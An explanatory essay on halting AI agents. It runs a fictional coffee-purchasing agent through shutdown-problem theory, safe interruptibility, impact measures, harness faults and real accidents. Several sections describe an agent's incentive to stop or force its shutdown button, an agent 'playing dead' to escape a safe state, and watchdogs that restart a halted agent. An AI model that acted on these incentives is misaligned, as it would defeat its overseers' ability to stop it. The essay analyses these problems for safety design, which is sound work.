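# What an AI agent should do when it is told to halt: commitments, records and dependent processes

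## AI agents, halt orders and what can be left behind

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps, often without human involvement between steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, buy supplies and keep records. A halt order is an instruction from an authorized person telling an agent to stop working. That person may have noticed an error, changed a plan or lost confidence in the agent. The order is likely to arrive while the agent is partway through a task. By then the agent may have placed orders with suppliers, made promises to customers, changed part of a set of records and started other programs that run without it. Ending the agent's own process does not resolve these matters, and how to handle them is a separate question from whether the agent obeys.

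### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that turns this text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness's work as a loop. The harness sends the model a request that contains the task and the conversation so far. The model's reply may include a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, such as sending an email or changing a row in a database. The harness decides whether the call may run. If so, it runs the call and sends the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the work is done or something cuts it short. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness also keeps the transcript, a log of the conversation and of the tool calls with their results, and receives the signal when a person presses Stop.

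Ending the loop is technically easy, because the model takes no further step if the harness sends no further request. However, the tools often run as separate processes, on the same computer or on another company's servers, and a tool that has already started can finish without the model.

An agent needs credentials to use accounts, such as passwords, login keys and tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission). Joshi's examples include keys for logging in to remote machines, cloud logins and tokens for publishing software packages. A token typically works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the agent that held it has stopped.

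An agent may also start a sub-agent, a second agent with its own loop and conversation, and hand it part of the task. It may create a scheduled job, a timetable entry that launches a program at a set time, unattended. Because software crashes, operators often install a watchdog, a program that checks whether another program is running and restarts it if it is not. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents in controlled environments, warns that delegated work, scheduled actions and independently running programs can all continue after the agent has ended. Saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations can also keep affecting other programs.

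### The roaster's purchasing agent

The example throughout is an invented coffee roasting company that uses an agent for its purchasing. The agent holds credentials for the company's email, its suppliers' ordering systems, its brokerage account and its stock database. When the head of purchasing gives the agent a halt order, the situation is as follows.

- **(A)** The agent has sent a $40,000 order for packaging, and the supplier has not acknowledged it. The order may have arrived or it may not.
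- **(B)** The agent has bought 100 tonnes of coffee but has not yet sold the futures that would offset a fall in the price. A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade at a later date, so whoever has sold one gains when the market price drops, and the gain makes up for the loss on the coffee itself. Until someone sells the futures, every fall of $100 per tonne costs the roaster $10,000.
- **(C)** The agent has promised a café, by email, to hold a price until Friday.
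- **(D)** The agent has updated 400 of 1,000 stock records. The other 600 still show the old figures.
- **(E)** A sub-agent is negotiating freight with a carrier.
- **(F)** A scheduled job reorders stock every night, whether or not the purchasing agent is running.
- **(G)** A watchdog starts a new copy of the agent whenever the agent falls silent.

Each item in this list was a sensible step or precaution on the assumption that the agent would go on working. The items differ in who depends on them. The café knows what it was promised and may be planning its menu around it, while the supplier in (A) may not know that any order exists. The exposure in (B) changes minute by minute with the coffee price, and involves no other party who would think to call. The one-word order "halt" applies to all seven items without distinguishing between them.

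### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The best-known theoretical work on switching off an AI starts from a different worry, that a capable agent might not allow it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it goes along with any step its makers see as correcting it, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist. The paper models a rational agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. For almost any such function, the agent has a reason to resist being switched off because it can expect a higher score if it stays on.

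"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) sets out the minimum requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system and any subsystems it creates.

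The shutdown problem formalizes a small part of the question of how an agent should respond to a halt order. The task is to write a utility function for an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when the programmers press the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its normal work well.

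The model has three moments. The agent acts, it then observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts once more. Write N for the score that rewards normal work and S for the score that rewards shutting down. The simplest combination is:

- if nobody presses the button, the agent's score is N;
- if the programmers press it, the agent's score is S, which takes a high value *h* when the agent's last action counts as a shutdown and a lower value when it does not.

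Soares and colleagues prove that this combination goes wrong if *h* is set too low or too high. Suppose, for example, that normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers press the button half the time. With *h* at 2, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 6. If it can give up one point of normal work to reduce the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 8.3, so it has an incentive to interfere. With *h* at 20, leaving the button alone yields 15, while giving up a point to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten yields 18.9. With *h* at 10, either kind of interference would lower the expected value.

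The obvious repair is therefore to add a correction term that keeps the two cases equal in value as circumstances change, a technique called utility indifference. This removes the incentives just described but creates a new one, to have the button pressed when things go badly. The corrected agent behaves as though nobody will press the button, so it ranks its options only by how well things go in the cases without a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the coin then lands heads in every case without a press. They conclude that no known proposal met all of their conditions.

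### What counts as shutting down

All of this reasoning depends on the phrase "counts as a shutdown". In the formal model, it is a predicate, a yes-or-no test on the agent's final action, and Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have already written it. In a footnote, they call this assumption unrealistic and add that adequately defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in its own right.

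Soares and colleagues return to this point near the end of the paper. They suggest that an agent that runs on one computer and has had little contact with the outside world could save its state to disk and turn off the power. The case is harder for an agent that has begun to construct a building. It could immediately stop controlling its heavy machinery, which might endanger people nearby. It could instead take down the unfinished structure, but parts of the agent would then have to remain active for hours or days. They do not choose between these options. They add that a policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems open to solutions that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

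Much of the later theory has not taken the matter further. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, describes an AI that follows one goal until someone presses the button and another afterwards. The post says the second goal presumably involves the AI shutting down itself and all its associated tools and "children", but sets this aside as "flavor text". It focuses on a puzzle about preferences. The agent should be unwilling to give up anything to move between pressed and unpressed outcomes but willing to give something up for improvements within each group, and no complete ranking of outcomes produces both behaviours. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* examines whether a compromise between a working sub-agent and a shutdown-seeking one would help, and assumes for simplicity that exactly one action causes shutdown. Nayebi (2026) restates the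 conditions of Soares and colleagues, beginning with the requirement that the agent willingly shut down if someone presses the button.

This simplification is defensible because an agent's incentive to tamper with a button can be studied without knowing in detail what the button does, as long as some action counts as shutting down. But a complete solution to the shutdown problem, as these works pose it, would give the roaster an agent that willingly shuts down when nobody has specified what shutting down involves.

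Recent experiments with working agents show a similar emphasis. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation and measures how the agent responds. The recording may come from a different agent, so the agent under test may have taken none of the actions in its apparent history. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a live task in which an agent runs a series of commands to check a server's health. After its first or second command, the agent receives a halt, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. It counts as stopped if it issues no further commands, and a separate measure records whether its final message mentions the halt or the reason for it.

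The measure works well for that task because the commands only read information (disk use, memory, the busiest processes), so an agent that stops midway leaves the server as it found it. The roaster's agent, however, could issue no further commands, explain in its last message why it had stopped, and earn full marks on both counts with all seven items still open.

### Why the question remains for an obedient agent

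Suppose the roaster's agent is fully corrigible and its only goal is to do what the head of purchasing says. It could end its process at once, leaving the company with 100 tonnes of coffee and no protection against a fall in price. Or it could sell the futures first, but then it would be making a new trade after a person with authority over it told it to stop. Either course could be seen as obedience. The agent's willingness to comply does not help it choose, because it lacks information about which result the order was meant to produce.

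The harness can also end the loop without input from the model, and the outcome then depends on how the harness is written. Joshi tested this on a self-built harness by interrupting a 30-second command from the keyboard. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command continued and completed its side effect. When Joshi instead killed the harness's engine outright, the command died with it in all three runs. These few trials, run on one program by its builder, are little evidence of how common the fault is. They do show that a stop can leave both an unwanted effect and a false record of it, even when the model does not resist.

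The packaging supplier, the café and the freight carrier have received no halt order and would have no duty to act on one. According to *Safe AI Evaluation*, shutdown reaches only activity still under the control of whoever orders it. Once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutting the agent down may not undo the effect.

Some engineers now treat ending an agent as a design problem in itself. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for system software that manages agents, notes that stopping an agent is not trivial when tool calls are outstanding or the agent has delegated its tokens. It recommends fixed clean-up rules, such as cancelling requests in progress, revoking tokens, closing sessions and saving a final audit record. These rules would clearly help with the roaster's sub-agent and its credentials. They are less obviously suited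 to a promise about the price of coffee, because the promise is in a café owner's inbox and the software can't close it like a session. Lawyers face a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state", and *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that whether an agent has reached one depends on exactly what someone stopped and what they preserved.

In one of the roaster's seven cases, (G), obeying the halt order triggers a restart. When the agent stops and goes silent, a watchdog that cannot distinguish a halted agent from a crashed one starts a new copy, which has never received a halt order.

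## Stopping an agent and halting its action

In everyday speech, "stopping" an agent can mean two things. An agent stops when its own process ends, regardless of what continues elsewhere. Its action halts when nothing it set going can produce further effects without a new decision by someone entitled to make it. The roaster's agent stops when its loop ends, but its action does not halt until someone has dealt with the packaging order, the unprotected coffee and the other open items.

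An effect here is any change outside the agent's process that follows from what the agent did, such as a supplier accepting an order or a loss on coffee the agent bought. These effects never run out, because coffee bought today will still affect the roaster's accounts next year. The phrase "without a new decision" therefore limits which effects count. Once the head of purchasing has reviewed the coffee purchase and chosen to keep it, later gains and losses follow from that choice. A halt thus requires someone with authority to close each open item or knowingly keep it, but the roaster does not have to undo everything. A halt also does not guarantee safety, since that person may choose badly and some situations get worse when everyone does nothing.

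An agent can be stopped without its action being halted, and the reverse is also possible. The roaster's agent can stop with all seven items still open. An agent that has nothing outstanding and is waiting for its next instruction is halted, even though its process is still running.

### Pause, cancel, crash, refusal and the null action

A pause suspends the agent's process and keeps its memory so the agent can resume later. Cancelling applies to a task rather than to the agent. The roaster can ask the supplier to cancel the packaging order while the agent keeps working, but the supplier may decline or have already shipped the order.

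A crash ends a process without anyone deciding to end it. It leaves the same things unfinished as a deliberate stop but calls for a different response, because operators usually want a crashed program to restart and a halted one to stay stopped. Joshi lists a fault, not yet confirmed by a test, in which the marker that records a crash remains after a deliberate stop, so the next restart resumes the work that a person had ended.

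An agent that refuses an action continues to run, and its earlier actions stand. People can also refuse, by denying permission for a tool call, and a harness can misreport a stop as this kind of refusal. Joshi describes stops that the harness later reports to the model as "denied, do not retry", although nobody had objected to the call. An agent that resumed work with that message in its history might avoid an acceptable action. Joshi proposes giving the model different messages for a call that did not run, a call that did not finish and a call that nobody refused.

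In formal models of agents, the null action is the option of doing nothing for one step. An agent that takes it is still running and may act at the next step. Conditions keep changing in the meantime, so for the roaster each null action leaves 100 tonnes of coffee unprotected a little longer.

### Four moments in the roaster's case

Four moments matter when an agent is told to halt: when someone gives the order, when the agent's process ends, when the last effect of its work occurs, and when the company knows the status of everything. The following timeline is invented, but it could happen without any unusual fault.

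| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 15:00:00 | The head of purchasing gives the halt order. |
| 15:00:05 | The harness ends the loop, and the agent's process ends. |
| 15:01 | The watchdog starts a new copy of the agent. An engineer shuts down both at 15:20, before the copy has sent anything. |
| 15:30 | The head of purchasing sells the futures and decides to honour the café's price. Coffee has fallen by $40 per tonne since the order, at a cost of $4,000. |
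| 15:40 | The packaging supplier's system accepts the $40,000 order from its queue. |
| 17:30 | The sub-agent agrees a freight rate with the carrier and finishes. |
| Wednesday 02:00 | The nightly job reorders stock from a database in which 600 of 1,000 records are out of date. |
| 09:00 | Staff find the night's orders and the freight deal, decide which to keep, and switch off the job. |
| 14:00 | The supplier confirms that it has the packaging order. The head of purchasing decides to keep it. |

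The agent stopped five seconds after the order, but the last effect of its work came eleven hours later, and the roaster did not know the status of everything until 23 hours after the order. Anyone watching only the agent's process would have thought the halt was complete at 15:00:05.

The halt began at 14:00 on Wednesday. Nothing new had happened since 02:00, but until 09:00 the nightly job was still scheduled to run again, and until 14:00 the supplier could have shipped the packaging without asking anyone. The roaster could recognise the nightly reorder as the last effect only after checking that nothing else was still to come. While the packaging order was in doubt, nobody could say whether the action had halted, which is why it matters to know the status of everything.

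### Six places to interrupt an agentic system

A deployed agent runs on equipment that belongs to several companies, although the timeline treats it as a single process that someone ends. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez identifies six sites where someone can interrupt an agent. One of them, the "program", corresponds roughly to the harness.

| Site | What an interruption ends | What survives | Who typically controls the site |
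|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a particular tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program running there | The model, and the possibility of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
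| The model's servers | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| Compute hardware | Access to processors | Systems on processors that someone has already acquired | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The local equipment | Every effect elsewhere, though the logs may not survive | Utility or data centre |

Perez does not present these as steps in a shutdown sequence or as a complete list. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the OpenAI agents involved communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

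Suppose the roaster's model provider stops answering its requests. If the purchasing agent and the freight sub-agent both depend on that model, neither can choose new actions. The nightly job still runs because it is an ordinary program. The harness may also handle the interruption as an outage. According to Joshi, harnesses commonly switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded or unavailable, and the backup may come from another vendor. When nobody is watching, a harness may also keep retrying an unresponsive provider for an hour or more. In either case, code written to make the agent reliable works against the interruption, without any resistance from the model.

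Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off access at the tool interfaces. This blocks the agent, the sub-agent and, if it uses the same logins, the nightly job. The agent can then no longer sell the futures, so a person with a separate login has to do it. Shutting down the program's server stops the agent but leaves those logins active, so a watchdog on another machine could start a copy with the same access.

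Cutting the power is the most drastic option and a poor one for the roaster. Perez warns that it may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened, and the roaster needs those logs to identify the 400 records the agent had changed. Interrupting the processors themselves is still mostly a proposal. Existing export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, and researchers have suggested chips that work only while their authorisation is periodically renewed. Neither measure is much use to a company that needs to halt a single purchasing agent.

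Interrupting an agent at any of the six sites cannot undo some of its effects. Perez calls this the "blind spot" of stopping, which covers messages sent, payments made and records changed, even in systems the deployer owns. The roaster fully controls its stock database, but interrupting the agent at any site still leaves 400 records changed and 600 unchanged. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found none that provides for interruption at several sites at once.

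### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders also distinguish stops by what they leave running. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power that feeds a machine's actuators, the parts that make it move. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes them as follows:

- In category 0, the machine stops because its actuators lose power immediately. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
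- In category 1, the actuators keep their power while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and lose it once the machine has stopped.
- In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled stop and the actuators keep their power afterwards.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that a robot can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the robot stays on its path until it stands still. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* says that with one of the company's robot controllers, the motors bring the robot to rest and lose power after about one second. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 stops for shutdown in the event of danger and reserves them for changes of operating mode.

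For an agent, the nearest equivalent of power is the model access and credentials it needs to act. Ending the process and revoking every credential at once resembles category 0. After this hard stop, the agent may take no further action and any remaining work falls to someone else. Letting the agent complete a bounded set of closing steps (its wind-down) before it loses access resembles category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its logins working resembles category 2. The restriction from wenglor applies well here, because a paused agent suspected of causing harm needs only a resume command to act again.

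The comparison is weaker on what happens after the stop. Machines also keep moving briefly after losing power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone of operation during its "coast down period". But that period is short, and all the moving parts are in one place. When a robot arm stands still with its power off, its action has usually halted too. An agent's orders and messages continue on equipment that other companies own and power. The categories describe how the roaster's agent might end, but they don't establish when the agent's action has halted.

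### Interruption as a change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines interruption mathematically and looks for conditions under which a learning agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. It treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the task the agent is learning.

The agent normally follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far. An interruption switches it to a second rule, the interruption policy. Leaving out the labels for time, Orseau and Armstrong define the combined behaviour as:

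> INTθ(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *h* is the history, all the agent's actions and observations so far, and *a* is a possible next action.
- π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it works normally.
- πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) is the probability that it takes action *a* under the interruption policy.
- I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses whether this history calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an authorised signal has arrived and 0 otherwise.
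- θ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how likely an interruption is to take effect.
- INTθ(π)(a | h), on the left, is the resulting probability that an interruptible agent takes action *a*.

Suppose the roaster's agent would place another order with probability 0.8, while the interruption policy never places one. A halt instruction arrives, so I(h) is 1. The probability of another order is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if θ is 0.9, and zero if θ is 1.

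Orseau and Armstrong allow the button to fail sometimes because an agent that someone always interrupts in a given situation may never learn what to do there. They start the limit below 1 and raise it towards 1 as the agent learns. They also stress that θ and I are part of the agent. These quantities describe how likely the agent is to switch policies once a person has pressed the button, not how likely the person is to press it.

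The formula requires someone to decide what the interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, does. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that a robot near a cliff could step away from the edge or immediately stop moving, and these two policies have different results. Their definition of safe interruptibility has to hold for any interruption policy, and they prove that some learning methods satisfy it, including a standard one called Q-learning. A strength of the theory is that the agent's learning does not depend on the designer having chosen a good policy. For the same reason, the proof does not help the designer choose one, and an agent could meet the definition even if its interruption policy walked the robot off the cliff.

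The interruption policy also takes the history *h* as an input, so the right response can depend on what the agent has already done. The roaster could specify a policy that sells futures if the agent has bought coffee without protection and does nothing otherwise. A builder whose harness simply ends the loop has in effect chosen, perhaps without noticing, a policy of doing nothing regardless of the history.

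One of Orseau and Armstrong's examples includes a step that the formula leaves out. A robot carries boxes in from outdoors, and when it rains a person quickly shuts it down and carries it inside. Shutting it down without moving it would leave it in the rain. After a hard stop, there is still a choice about what should happen next, but someone other than the agent has to act on it.

### Hard cases for the definitions

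Tool calls still in progress are the most common difficulty. In Joshi's interruption test, the harness reported a command as aborted but kept running until the command finished about 30 seconds later. By the definitions used here, the agent had neither stopped nor halted when the message appeared. Similarly, Joshi's harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command still completed its side effect and kept the harness waiting for 45 seconds. Both commands ran locally, so killing the right processes would have ended them. But if the roaster's agent has already sent a request to a supplier, killing every local process does not withdraw it. The agent has stopped, but its action has not halted until someone finds out what happened to the request and decides what to do about it.

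If the harness has asked a person to approve a tool call and the request is still on screen after a stop, Joshi notes that a late click on "Allow" can also run the call. The person is entitled to approve it, but the click should count as the new decision that the definition of a halt requires only if the person knows that the agent has been told to halt. The request predates the order, so the person may click without having heard about the order. Joshi's safer rule is that a stop withdraws every open approval request.

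Preventing an action can itself be an effect, as locks show. A lock is a marker that keeps other programs from changing a file while one program works on it. Suppose the roaster's agent locked the stock file before updating it and stopped after 400 records. The agent now does nothing, yet warehouse staff cannot record a delivery. Each blocked update is a consequence of the agent's earlier action, so the action has not halted. Some systems instead use a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time. According to Joshi, the advantage is that no stale lock remains, but every write must be checked. Once the lease expires, the roaster's staff can use the file again, but they get no warning that 600 of its records are old.

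Some agents respond to an order by finishing the work they have and taking no more, which engineers call draining. A draining agent has neither stopped nor halted, although it may eventually do both. Draining conflicts with a rule Joshi proposes for all harnesses, that a harness starts no tools and sends no requests to the model once it has accepted a stop. Both conventions are reasonable, but an operator who expects one and gets the other will misread what the agent is doing. It can also be unclear which work is new. Selling the futures completes the coffee purchase but is also a new trade, and the sub-agent cannot finish its negotiation without making new offers. An instruction to "finish what you have started" is therefore sufficient only if someone has listed the steps it covers.

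Pausing an agent suspends its process and preserves its memory, but it does not halt the agent's action, because any deadline the agent has set continues to run. Suppose the roaster's agent has offered a second carrier a contract that is open until 17:00, and someone pauses the agent from 15:00 to 18:00. The offer lapses at 17:00 without anyone having decided to let it go, and the carrier may have spent the afternoon waiting for an answer to a question about it. When the agent resumes, its memory still lists the offer as open, and it will negotiate on that basis unless it checks the time. A halt would have required someone to look at the offer before 17:00 and choose whether to extend it, withdraw it or let it expire.

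## Safe states, and situations in which doing nothing is harmful

When a halt order arrives, someone needs time to find out what the agent has left unfinished and decide what to do about it. A safe state provides that time, because it is a condition in which the task can go without the agent's attention for a stated period without unacceptable harm. For many tasks, the agent reaches a safe state by doing nothing more, but for others, such as driving a car round a bend, doing nothing is dangerous.

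### What makes a state safe

Whether a state is safe depends on how long it has to last, how much harm is acceptable and who takes over. The roaster's stock database, with 400 of its 1,000 records updated, is safe on Tuesday afternoon but not at 02:00, when the nightly job uses it to place orders. A company that can absorb a $20,000 loss may accept holding 100 tonnes of unprotected coffee overnight, but the same loss could ruin another company. Leaving the head of purchasing to sell the futures is safe only if that person knows about the coffee and has a working login.

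A safe state can depend on something that the next person switches off, as happened in a train accident in Quebec in July 2013. *The Law of Stop* recounts that an engineer parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how crews must secure unattended trains.

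In mathematical work on shutdown, "safe state" usually has a narrower meaning. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave once it has entered them. The modeller can add conditions, for example that the agent has created no remote sub-agents. The paper also describes "playing dead", in which an agent moves to a state that closely resembles a safe one but from which it can escape. The basic definition guarantees that the agent stays off, but it doesn't cover how stopping affects whatever the agent was doing. The modeller can count only harmless shutdowns as safe, but then has to specify which ones are harmless.

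### The assumption that inaction is safe

The idea that doing nothing is a neutral choice has a formal counterpart in research on side effects. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

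> total reward = r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state that results from the agent's action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing for a step as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, so this baseline also describes a brief hard stop.

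This inaction baseline has two main versions. The first is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and it can encourage the agent to undo its own useful work. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise version removes this incentive by assuming only that the agent skipped its latest action.

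The stepwise version fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since the baseline already contains a crash, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline but note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the objection to any task that needs a sequence of actions and where a sudden interruption does harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that starting the baseline at the beginning of the task does not always help either, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. They suggest that experts could design a baseline known to be safe, but regard the general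 problem as open for tasks that require continuous control.

One reply is that these critics expect too much of the baseline. The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that the baseline represents what happens by default and should not be taken as a safe course of action. It is used to separate the outcomes an agent causes from those that would have happened anyway. This is a good defence of the penalty, but it does not support using "do nothing" as an agent's halt behaviour.

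The same paper gives an example much like the roaster's problem. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. In the roaster's case, buying 100 tonnes of coffee corresponds to opening the door, and selling the futures corresponds to closing it.

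### A reactor after the chain reaction has stopped

A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after a successful stop. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material it has produced continues to decay and give off heat, and no switch can turn this off. A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the decay heat as a fraction of full power:

> P/P₀ = 0.0622 × (t^−0.2 − (t + R)^−0.2)

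P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power, P is the decay heat, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and R is the number of seconds for which the reactor had been running. For a reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly the size of a large power station, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
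| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces enough heat to melt if it isn't cooled. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and the fuel in all three melted.

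Chemical plants have a similar problem. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez explains that a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that an abrupt halt can release them. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. Engineers can also design equipment so that doing nothing is safer. In one common design, a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

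Unlike a reactor's decay heat, the risk from the roaster's unprotected coffee purchase grows with time. A cooling system that can handle the first hour's heat will have less to remove the next day. The range of possible coffee prices widens, so a purchase that is tolerable to leave unprotected for ten minutes may be intolerable by the next morning.

### Two cases with driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at about 7 miles per hour.

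In a recall report to the federal road safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the car's collision detection software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. The car was programmed to respond to such a collision by pulling over out of traffic. California had already suspended the company's permits to operate driverless taxis. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

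Pulling over is often sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Here, however, the car was in a safer state after its first stop than while it was pulling over. The software moved the car again based on an incorrect assessment of what had just happened, without first establishing where the woman was.

A car can also make matters worse after a crash because nobody has defined what it should do. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports on a driving model trained only on successful drives, so it had no examples of how to behave after a collision. In simulation, the model often kept accelerating after a crash and caused further impacts. The scoring could favour this behaviour, because a car that drove on might get clear and resume its route, while a car that stood still risked a "vehicle blocked" infraction that could end the route.

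In the second case, the cars stayed where they were. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car can send remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, there were so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

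The company said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. For the passengers in a single car, waiting a few minutes for an answer was probably safe. Waiting did more harm when many cars did it at once, because they blocked streets that other people needed. It also depended on a limited number of remote staff, and the event that made the cars ask for help also overloaded those staff.

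No fixed rule about moving or standing still would have worked in both cases. A rule to stand still would have kept the pedestrian in the Cruise case from being dragged, but it would have worsened the traffic jam in the Waymo case. Railways can avoid part of this problem by choosing where a train stops. On current British trains, according to *The Law of Stop*, a passenger alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

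### A condition for keeping a safe state within reach

These cases suggest a restriction on what an agent does before any halt order arrives. A fallback policy is a prepared rule for what happens after the order, whether the agent itself, another program or a person carries it out. The agent may take an action only if the fallback policy can still reach a safe state within time T with probability at least 1 − δ:

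> P(F reaches a safe state within T | h, a) ≥ 1 − δ

As in Orseau and Armstrong's formula, *h* is the history and *a* is a possible next action. F is the fallback policy and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Waiting counts as an action because a safe state can become unreachable while the agent waits.

Requiring a safe region to remain reachable is an established idea in control engineering, and Krakovna and colleagues cite several examples. In the simplest version of their measure, reachability is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever getting from one state to another. The condition here is stricter because it sets a deadline and counts only a fallback that someone has prepared, since even the best possible rescue doesn't help if nobody is ready to carry it out.

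In the coffee purchase, suppose the roaster accepts an overnight loss of up to $5,000, and the price falls by more than $200 per tonne on fewer than one night in a hundred, a risk the company treats as acceptable. Holding 25 tonnes of unprotected coffee is then a safe state, since a $200 fall would cost $5,000, but holding 100 tonnes is not, since the same fall would cost $20,000. The company sets T at 15 minutes and δ at 0.01, and the fallback is to sell the futures.

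- If the agent may sell the futures itself during a wind-down, and such sales go through in time in 99.5% of cases, it may buy all 100 tonnes at once.
- If the exchange is about to close, and the chance of completing the sale in time is only 90%, it may not.
- If the halt is a hard stop, the head of purchasing has to sell the futures. Suppose that this person can respond in time on 90% of occasions. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.995, or about 90%, and the agent may not buy all 100 tonnes at once.

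The agent could still buy the full amount in four lots of 25 tonnes, selling the futures for each lot before buying the next. The unprotected amount would then never exceed 25 tonnes, so even a hard stop would leave the coffee purchase in a safe state. This requires more trades, and the market may move between them. The condition therefore affects the size and order of the agent's actions more than whether it can do the job.

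The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. The roaster would probably estimate them from ordinary days, but people tend to issue halt orders when something unusual is happening, and the same disturbance may disable the fallback. A 1% failure rate also looks small for one agent, but a company that issues 1,000 halt orders a year would have about ten failures.

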